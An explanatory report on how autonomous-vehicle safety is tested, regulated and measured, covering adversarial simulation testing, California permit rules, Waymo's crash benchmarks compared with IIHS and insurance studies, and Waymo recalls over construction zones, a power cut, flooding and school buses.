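Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car is as safe as a human driver and think there is a 10% chance that its death rate is ten times the human rate. After 20 million miles without a death, they can be 98.5% sure that it is as safe. If the death rate they fear is only twice the human rate, the same miles raise their confidence to just 92%. Test miles can therefore rule out a very dangerous car much sooner than a slightly worse one. The researcher agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the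 result depends heavily on how confident the engineers were at the start.

### Speeding up the test with hostile traffic

Most simulated miles are uneventful, like most real ones. To estimate a crash rate *p* to within 30% at 90% confidence, a tester needs about 30/*p* runs, enough to produce about 30 crashes. In Feng and colleagues' simplest experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway and crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million runs. An ordinary test would therefore need about 190 million runs to estimate that rate with the same precision.

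Feng and colleagues reduce this number by training the surrounding cars to create danger. At selected moments, a nearby car might cut in or brake hard. This produces far more crashes than normal traffic would, so each one has to count for less. The estimated crash rate is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *Aᵢ* × *P*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

where *Aᵢ* is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. *P*(*xᵢ*) is the probability of the other cars' movements in normal traffic, and *q*(*xᵢ*) is their probability in the hostile test.

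Suppose a self-driving car pulls out round a double-parked van, and an oncoming driver speeds up to get through first. If real drivers do this one time in 10,000 and the test makes it happen one time in 10, each crash that follows counts as 1/1,000 of a crash. Two such crashes in 1,000 test runs then give an estimated crash rate of two in a million.

The surrounding cars learn when to attack through reinforcement learning. They earn a higher reward when their choices make the final crash estimate more precise. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because nearly all moments of driving are safe, and only the few risky ones are useful for training. Feng and colleagues' method, dense deep reinforcement learning, removes the safe moments and joins the critical ones. In a simpler demonstration, where the surrounding cars earned 20 points for causing a crash, the method removed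 99.3% of the time steps. Cars trained on the remaining steps learned to cause more crashes, while cars trained on all the data did not improve.

| Test | Ordinary runs needed | Runs with hostile traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
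| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the first test, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary simulations and obtained the same crash rate within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the method works in a simulator. In the last two tests, a real Lincoln sedan drove on an empty track and reacted to virtual cars. Nobody could drive 25 million ordinary runs on a track, so the largest speed-ups were calculated rather than measured.

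Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they match, on average, those from simulated normal traffic. If that traffic is unrealistic, the method produces a wrong estimate, though it does so faster than simulating normal traffic would. In the example with the van, if real drivers speed up five times as often as drivers in the traffic model, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. Additional hostile runs would not correct this, because the error is in *P*. The test also has to give some probability to every manoeuvre that could cause a crash, or it will miss the crashes caused by the manoeuvres it leaves out.

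The experiments concentrate on surrounding vehicles and road layouts, which is the method's largest gap for a dense city. To use it for San Francisco, a developer would need equally reliable probabilities for pedestrians stepping off the kerb and cyclists swerving round vans. Until then, the method is most useful for finding weaknesses in the software and comparing versions of it.

### Permits in California and rules elsewhere

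California's DMV decides whether a car may drive on public roads without a human driver. The company has to describe its safety case, including how it deals with system faults, hazards in normal operation, AI safety, cybersecurity and daily operations. It doesn't have to submit all the evidence, which the DMV says could be "highly technical and voluminous". Companies also have to state which standards and methods they used, because the agency recognises several valid approaches and doesn't prescribe a single standard.

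After granting a permit, the DMV can request information about incidents and limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Companies have to report miles driven, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. They have to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

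The DMV can revoke a permit if a car poses an unreasonable risk or an "imminent hazard", which the January draft defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the agency could finish an investigation. In November 2026, the DMV cited an imminent hazard when it barred Waymo from freeways, but it did not revoke the company's permit. Waymo said it would continue testing on freeways with safety drivers, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so on those roads it returned to the stage before driverless operation.

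The Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. Its pilot permits have allowed companies to offer free rides, while its deployment permits have allowed them to charge fares. In August 2023, it voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from city officials. According to Inside Global Tech, the DMV's 2026 rules left the Commission's requirements unchanged. The DMV and the Commission can grant their approvals at different times. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the Mexican border in November 2025, but Waymo still needed the Commission's approval to serve San Diego.

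Under federal rules in the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet national standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no driving test for software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and seek recalls. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car entered service in Austin.

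In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compares UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, with the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. Both require the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties the acceptable risk to the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive. This matters in a dense city, because a crash rate that is good for a motorway is a poor standard for a street full of pedestrians.

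Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is closer to NIEON, a model of an unimpaired and always attentive driver, than to an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then.

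### Who checks the developer's case

A fair criticism of safety cases is that developers write and judge their own. Waymo chose the test scenarios, built the simulator, set NIEON's reaction time and decided what counted as a pass. It also benefits commercially from launching early. Even honest engineers can reach different answers. *Risk Management Core* points out that estimates of risk depend partly on an engineer's experience and knowledge of the system.

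An outside auditor can check whether the evidence in a safety case exists, whether engineers followed their own procedures, and whether failed tests led to changes. An audit is much less likely to reveal a scenario that nobody thought of. If the company pays the auditor and sets the scope, the auditor also has some reason to avoid difficult questions.

Publishing the methods lets outsiders look for weaknesses. For example, Kusano and colleagues report that the scenario set missed a quarter of the conflicts in the review, and that the track comparison relied on soft dummies. But outsiders can't repeat the tests without the scenarios, the simulator and the software, and they can't judge how demanding the tests were without NIEON's reaction times.

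The DMV can refuse a permit, demand information and restrict a fleet. But it bases permit decisions largely on the company's description of its own evidence. It judges that evidence against a limit that the rules don't define, so outsiders who disagree with a decision have no published threshold to compare it with.

A stronger check would test the software on scenarios that the developer hasn't seen. A regulator or independent laboratory could collect them from crash reports, other companies' incidents and street recordings, then have the company run its release candidate on them under supervision. Safety Pool, a project mentioned by Kusano and colleagues for sharing test scenarios between organisations, already provides some of the groundwork. The laboratory would have to adapt the scenarios to each company's sensors and replace them regularly, because developers would start to train on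 any they had seen. It would also have to confirm on a track that the company's simulator reproduced them accurately.

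## What crash records in San Francisco and other cities show

Once a driverless service is running, its crash record tests the safety case's prediction that the cars would be safe without a driver. Waymo publishes the largest such record. As of late November 2026, its latest figures ran through the end of June, by which time its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, including 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

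The crash counts come from reports that operators have had to file with NHTSA since 2021. Until June 2025, operators had to report even trivial contact, so raw counts are a poor measure of safety. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites 797 reported Waymo crashes in six months. But in 41% of all Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more. Comparisons with human drivers therefore focus on injuries and airbag deployments.

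### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets and counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair one to compare with Waymo's, because a Waymo car is usually only one of the vehicles in a crash.

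NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. To correct for this, Waymo in effect multiplies the injury rate for human drivers by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Waymo also weights the benchmark by where its cars drive:

*B* = Σₖ *wₖ*(*Cₖ*/*Mₖ*)

Here *Cₖ* is the number of human-driven vehicles that crashed in area *k* of the map, *Mₖ* is the number of miles people drove there, and *wₖ* is the share of Waymo's miles in that area. Suppose people have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the outer districts. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, the city average is 3.2. For a robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown, the benchmark is 6.2.

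In San Francisco, the benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, which would mean about 553 in 82.4 million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would mean about 55 over the same distance.

### Comparing five cities

The rates in the table are injury crashes per million miles, and the expected crashes are the miles multiplied by the human benchmark.

| City | Miles (millions) | Human benchmark | Expected crashes | Waymo's rate | Reduction |
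|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 0.81 | 87% |

The benchmark crash rate for human drivers is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rates in the two cities are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Dense streets may produce more of the conflicts that Waymo's cars are best at avoiding, or the San Francisco benchmark may be too high.

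The pooled reduction of 82% depends heavily on San Francisco's benchmark, because the city accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected injury crashes. In the other four cities combined, the reduction is 73%.

The result for airbag deployments depends much less on San Francisco. The human rate there is 1.93 per million miles, only about 1.5 times the rate in Phoenix, and the city accounts for 36% of the expected deployments. The pooled reduction is still 82%, so the overall result doesn't rest on one city's injury benchmark. Injury rates may differ more between the two cities because San Francisco has many more pedestrians and cyclists, and crashes that injure them rarely set off an airbag, or because police in the two cities record injuries differently.

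Serious injuries are much rarer. Waymo's percentages imply three serious-injury crashes, against about 58 expected. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time, so the count could still rise. It doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

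### Where the gain is smaller

Waymo's improvement varies widely by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

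Intersections account for almost half of the injury crashes avoided. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes that still happened, and in most of them another driver probably ran into the Waymo car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, reports two crashes up to 2024 in which a driverless Waymo hit the vehicle ahead and 13 in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91% below that of human drivers, and its rate of being hit from behind was 40% below.

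A self-driving car can do a lot to avoid hitting the car ahead, but less to stop another driver from hitting it, and braking abruptly can make that more likely. The 40% reduction is some evidence that Waymo's cars don't provoke these crashes, but with only 13 cases, the data are also consistent with no difference from human drivers.

### The IIHS study and the San Francisco benchmark

Teoh and colleagues tested Waymo's claim without adding unreported crashes to the human total. They reviewed 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They discarded 78% of the reports, even though they kept the doubtful cases. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% below the human rate in the same urban areas, and their injury-crash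 rate was 81% below the human one.

These judgements are subjective, and the study relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. Two of the three researchers had worked with Waymo employees on a checklist for such comparisons. Even so, the researchers used a different method and a less favourable benchmark and reached a similar result for injuries.

In San Francisco, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% lower. That figure is based on 25 crashes, so the true reduction could be from about 4% to 58%. The comparison also puts Waymo at a disadvantage because its cars drove mainly in the city itself, while the human data cover a wider urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo (2025) adds that California's police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property.

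In IIHS data, 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Part of the difference arises because drivers have to report damage above $300 in Arizona, while the threshold in California is $1,000. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) also suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent reporting. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about 75% lower than that of human drivers, but with only five such crashes, the estimate ranges from 43% to 92%.

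Waymo's benchmarks can also be checked against the study by Teoh and colleagues, which gives human injury rates of 1.33 per million miles for Phoenix and 1.27 for the San Francisco area. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark for Phoenix would fall from 1.95 to 1.33, which matches the study's rate. Its San Francisco benchmark would fall from 6.71 to 4.56, still 3.6 times the study's rate for the San Francisco area.

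Most of that remaining gap probably comes from geography. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but neither source shows how much higher the benchmark should be. Waymo also uses one national estimate for the share of crashes that go unreported, though it acknowledges that the share may vary by place. Even against the IIHS figure of 1.27, which is a harsh test, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 47% lower. The reduction in San Francisco is therefore substantial under either benchmark, though the 90% figure depends on Waymo's.

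In the IIHS data, Waymo had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. Three crashes are too few to confirm or contradict the 86% reduction in Waymo's much larger record.

### Insurance claims, ride-hail drivers and crash types

Insurance claims are another way to get around the gaps in police records. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over those miles. The claim rates were 88% and 92% lower, respectively, than those for human drivers. The Waymo and Swiss Re study covers claims made by other people, so it is most informative about crashes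 for which Waymo might be liable.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, criticise an earlier, smaller version of this study for estimating how far the insured people drove and for combining data from San Francisco and Phoenix, which made it impossible to see how the two cities differed.

Chen and Shladover's own study covers only San Francisco and excludes freeways. It compares the cars with Uber's human drivers in 2020, whose work is closer to a robotaxi's than ordinary driving is. Supervised test cars crashed at nearly the same rate per mile as Uber's drivers, driverless Waymo cars at a lower rate, and driverless Cruise cars at a higher one. They say the samples were too small to support conclusions about safety, and the pandemic also made 2020 an unusual year for traffic. Still, the Cruise result suggests that removing the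 driver doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Cruise claimed 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Its benchmark was one human crash per 15,414 miles (the 24,800 km cited earlier). That is about 65 crashes per million miles, or 27 times the police-reported rate in the IIHS study. Chen and Shladover point out that the underlying research may have counted some crashes twice, and that the citywide rate it used was higher than the rate its researchers had most confidence in. A company can make the same cars look much safer by choosing a human benchmark that counts more crashes.

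Comparing crash types doesn't require mileage data, so the comparison can include every operator. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the crash reports, then compared the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 19% to 56% as large.

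In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers as a group, the two are equally common.

These findings agree with Waymo's breakdown, but they can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes, so the findings are weak evidence about its rivals. The language model correctly classified only 74% of the crash types that could be checked. Its errors work against the single-vehicle finding, while the result for turns is harder to verify.

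### What Tesla and Zoox publish

The study in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates only for Waymo because no federal rule requires companies to report how far they drive, and only Waymo had published its driverless mileage. The researchers found 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles, with or without a safety driver, but couldn't calculate a rate.

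Tesla has since published a total of 3.1 million miles and reports no injuries. It drove most of those miles in Austin, where human drivers would have about 10 injury crashes over that distance, according to Waymo's benchmark. At Waymo's own injury crash rate in Austin, the expected number would be 1.6, and a car that safe would have a 20% chance of having none.

If Tesla counts injuries the way Waymo does, its record is probably better than an average driver's would be. But the record is too short to show whether Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's. Tesla may also drive on easier streets than those used to set Waymo's benchmark. Researchers would need Tesla's mileage by area and details of each crash to check this.

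### Objections to the comparison

Waymo counts its own miles, describes its own crashes and builds the benchmark. It defends this by saying that crash reports are compulsory, that its methods have passed peer review, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. These safeguards help outsiders check the arithmetic but are less useful for checking the inputs. Researchers can partly check the mileage in California, where the regulator collects it, but in other states they have to trust Waymo's figure.

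The wording of the reports can also mislead. Jang found 26 crashes in which the points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party. The language model classified only seven of them that way based on the operators' descriptions. Studies that rely on such descriptions, including the IIHS study, could therefore understate the cars' role in crashes. This problem affects injury and airbag counts less because operators record them in separate fields.

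Even compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims in the insurance study. This addresses another complaint, relayed by Infobae, that average human drivers are too easy to beat because their cars are often old, and that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking also mainly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, whereas Waymo's largest gains are at intersections.

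The average crash rate for human drivers includes drunk and distracted drivers, however. Waymo says it can't calculate a rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's crash record therefore doesn't show that its cars meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver.

The mix of roads in the benchmark is also open to question. Waymo matches human driving to its own by area, but not by street. If people crash mostly on one fast road that Waymo's routes avoid, the benchmark for that area will be too high. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although the limit was unknown for nearly a quarter of the human crashes.

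The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day, which could make Waymo look worse by comparison. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If Waymo's share is higher because its cars drive more at night, adjusting for time of day would raise the benchmark.

Crashes of driverless cars look milder partly because the cars are often empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars.

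In Jang's sample, 28% of the driverless crashes caused an injury, rising to 44% when someone was aboard. If every Waymo car had carried a passenger, Waymo might have had about 1.6 times as many injury crashes, which would lower the overall reduction from 82% to roughly 72%. The estimate is rough because trips with passengers may happen on different streets and at different times. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that there is a similar reduction in crashes that set off airbags, which inflate whether or not anyone is aboard.

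Jang points out in his paper on insurance pricing that each software release can change the risk. Pooling miles from different releases can therefore hide a recent increase in risk. Waymo replies that newer miles make up most of the total and that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics.

If a faulty release doubled Waymo's injury-crash rate and drove 24 million miles before anyone replaced it, it would have about 32 injury crashes instead of 16. The increase would stand out in that release's own record, but adding its crashes and miles to the existing record would lower the reported reduction in injury crashes only from 82% to 81%.

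Outsiders can partly separate the periods by comparing data releases. *Data*, an Arizona news report, gives Waymo's Phoenix figures through December 2025 as 68.6 million miles and 0.58 injury crashes per million miles. Subtracting these from the totals through June 2026 leaves about 12 injury crashes in 23.5 million miles, or roughly 0.5 per million. These figures show no sign that safety declined in Phoenix, though several software versions may have driven those miles. Waymo could answer the objection better by publishing its injury rate for each quarter or major software release.

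The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a separate analysis. The 82% figure is therefore not evidence that freeway service, which California stopped in November 2026, is safe, though the exclusion doesn't weaken the evidence about city streets.

### Harms that are not crashes

Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes that involve contact with its car, because police data treat human-driven vehicles the same way. If a robotaxi stops in a bike lane and a cyclist swerves around it into another car, the crash is left out unless one of them also touches the robotaxi.

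The San Francisco Bicycle Coalition's director says Waymo's cars pull into bike lanes "all the time" to pick up and drop off passengers, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox*. Waymo reportedly told campaigners that passengers expect this. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Reporting blocked bike lanes and stranded cars alongside crash rates would meet part of his criticism.

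Streetsblog also points out that San Francisco as a whole has not become safer. The city recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, while deaths rose from 26 to 27. But Waymo's fleet is too small for citywide totals to disprove the company's claim about crashes per mile. Waymo drove roughly 37 million miles in the area in 2025. Even if every one of those miles had replaced a human-driven mile, Waymo's benchmark implies about 146 fewer police-recorded injury crashes, equal to about 5% of the city's injury count. Other changes in traffic could easily hide a drop of that size.

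Some robotaxi rides replace public transport or are trips that people would not otherwise have made. David Zipper, who writes about transport for Bloomberg, warns that robotaxis could be safer per mile and still add crashes by adding traffic. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. That is the wrong test, because if none of the rides replaced human driving, even a small amount of robotaxi traffic would add some crashes.

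Waymo's effect on the number of injury crashes depends on how many of its rides replace car trips. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 18% of the human injury-crash rate per mile. If each passenger mile also requires an empty mile, the rate per passenger mile doubles to about 36% of the human rate. In that case, the service reduces injury crashes only if more than about 36% of its passenger miles replace miles people would have driven. Streetsblog reports that Waymo offered no proof that it is getting people out of their own cars.

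### Why the record can't separate simulation from street data

A low crash rate reflects the whole service, including its sensors, maps, choice of routes, obedience to speed limits and remote staff, not just the driving policy. Waymo trains that policy on both street recordings and simulation, and crash records can't show how much each contributes. Comparing cities doesn't help, because Waymo uses both kinds of training for all of them.

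To separate the two on the road, Waymo would have to run two versions on the same streets at the same time, one of them trained with less simulation. Suppose one version had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other 20% fewer. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each version would need to drive

*n* = 7.84(0.67 + 0.536)/(0.67 − 0.536)² ≈ 530 million miles

If Waymo split its 4 million miles a week equally between the versions, the test would take about five years. If one version had half the crash rate of the other, 70 million miles each would be enough, which would take about eight months. But Waymo would have to keep the worse version on public roads for that long, so simulators and test tracks are better places to compare training methods.

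## Failures on the road that testing had missed

Most of the failures that led regulators to act against Waymo between late 2025 and late 2026 injured nobody, so they barely affect its crash rates. Cars entered closed lanes, drove past stopped school buses or blocked intersections. The most detailed accounts are in recall reports, which a manufacturer has to file with NHTSA when it finds a safety defect, even if a software update can fix it. Waymo wrote these reports, so the causes in them are the company's explanations, not an investigator's findings.

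### Freeway construction zones

The fullest public record of a fix that failed comes from freeways rather than dense city streets. Waymo began driverless freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

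Despite those changes, on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and entered an active construction zone. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that on a trip that month his car sped up among construction signs, with police behind it, before leaving the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars.

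According to the recall report, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The report doesn't specify which cars had which fault. Better sensors wouldn't correct the second fault, which lies in how the software ranks dangers. Suppose braking hard for the cones carries a 2% risk that a car behind will hit the robotaxi, and the software assigns such a crash a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty for braking is then 20. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is only 5, the software will steer the car between the cones, although there may be workers behind them.

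Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. The first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received the next day, described the remedy only in general terms. According to the July version, the update improves recognition of construction zones, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may already be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and let remote staff give more help. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026) dates the return to July.

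The fix did not prevent further incidents. Waymo later reported eight in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The three on 9 November probably involved the cars that entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

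The California DMV's order barring Waymo from freeways took effect on 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the events of May. Those earlier measures had therefore already failed when the DMV decided to issue the order.

The reports list 13 cars that entered closures in the 38 days to 18 May, and 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. The June update may still have helped. Waymo had more cars by the autumn and had added freeway service in Austin, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen. Outsiders would need the freeway mileage for both periods to check.

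The incidents also came in groups, with five cars on one day, seven on another and three on a third. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure. If ten human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of entering a closed lane, three or more will enter about once in 8,800 closures. If ten robotaxis all respond alike and their software gets 1% of closures wrong, all ten will enter once in 100 closures. The average number of entries is the same in both cases, but several robotaxis are far more likely to drive in among the workers at the same closure.

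A company can limit this by closing the road to the rest of its fleet as soon as one car makes the mistake. The June remedy included operational changes of roughly this kind, yet three cars entered the Burlingame closure. The public accounts don't give the time between the first car and the third, so it's unclear whether Waymo could realistically have stopped the others.

Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November that covers 4,488 vehicles. The temporary remedy is to keep them off freeways. Rivers reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November, and the DMV's order appeared to be still in force. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It is sensible to require more than a fix for the Burlingame failure, since the Interstate 280 incident involved no cones.

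### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also requested confirmation from remote staff. Three days later, Waymo said publicly that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that a surge of requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited where they were and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service on the evening of 20 December.

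Testing one car can't reveal this failure, because the time a car waits for staff to answer its request depends on how many other cars are also waiting. If λ requests arrive per minute and staff can answer μ per minute, the backlog grows by λ − μ requests each minute when λ is greater than μ.

Suppose 20 people answer the cars' requests for help and each request takes half a minute, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day the fleet might send 10 a minute, and a car gets its answer in half a minute. If a power cut raises that to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After a quarter of an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than seven minutes to reach the front of the queue. The stationary cars then block other cars, which may ask for help too. Each car is following a procedure that worked well when engineers tested it on one car at a time.

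Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was smaller. It announced that it would improve its emergency procedures and send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That information should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes a human check at those intersections. Only another large power cut, or a simulation of the whole fleet and its support staff, could show whether the change works.

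Waymo's cars also disrupted San Francisco's traffic during the Fourth of July fireworks, according to CBS News. The report gives no cause, so it isn't clear whether remote staff were again the bottleneck. But a fireworks display, like a power cut, affects many cars in one part of the city at once.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the defect makes its cars slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads, and warns that a car could go out of control.

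Detecting the water was therefore at most part of the problem. Cars often drive safely through shallow water, and deep water may look the same on the surface. The software has to weigh the risk of stopping unnecessarily on a fast road against the risk of losing control in deep water. Too small a penalty for entering deep water, like too small a penalty for collisions, would make the car drive on when it should stop. Waymo hasn't said how its software makes this choice, but weighing these risks badly would produce the behaviour it reported.

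Waymo limited where and when the cars could drive but didn't change how they drove. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Waymo's recall, filed on 6 May, covers 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA pointed out that the report didn't describe a final remedy and required an amended report.

The temporary restrictions may have been too narrow. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April restrictions applied only to faster roads, so they may not have covered those streets. Water may also have collected in places or at times that Waymo's weather controls hadn't marked as risky.

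In February, two months before the incident, Waymo showed a flooded cul-de-sac in a demonstration of its world model. The company could therefore generate a flooded street, but it hasn't published what it used to train or test its driving software, so it is unknown whether that included one. A cul-de-sac would also be a poor test for this defect, because cars enter it slowly and can usually turn round. A driver on a 40 mph road has to decide much earlier and may have traffic close behind.

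### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began setting off too early after stopping for a school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two pieces of software with different purposes.

Waymo's software had a feature to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In a release dated 20 August, Waymo introduced a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the road. The feature had been in use for some time before the release without causing this problem.

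Testing the two features separately could easily miss this. A prediction may be more accurate on average and still trigger the wrong rule in one kind of scene. To find the fault before release, engineers would have needed scenes in which a car waited beside a school bus for long enough, and a score that counted moving off as a failure even when no child was near. The car would have passed a test that counted only collisions. Self-play policies in the Tartu study had a similar fault, often ignoring stop signs when nobody else was at the intersection.

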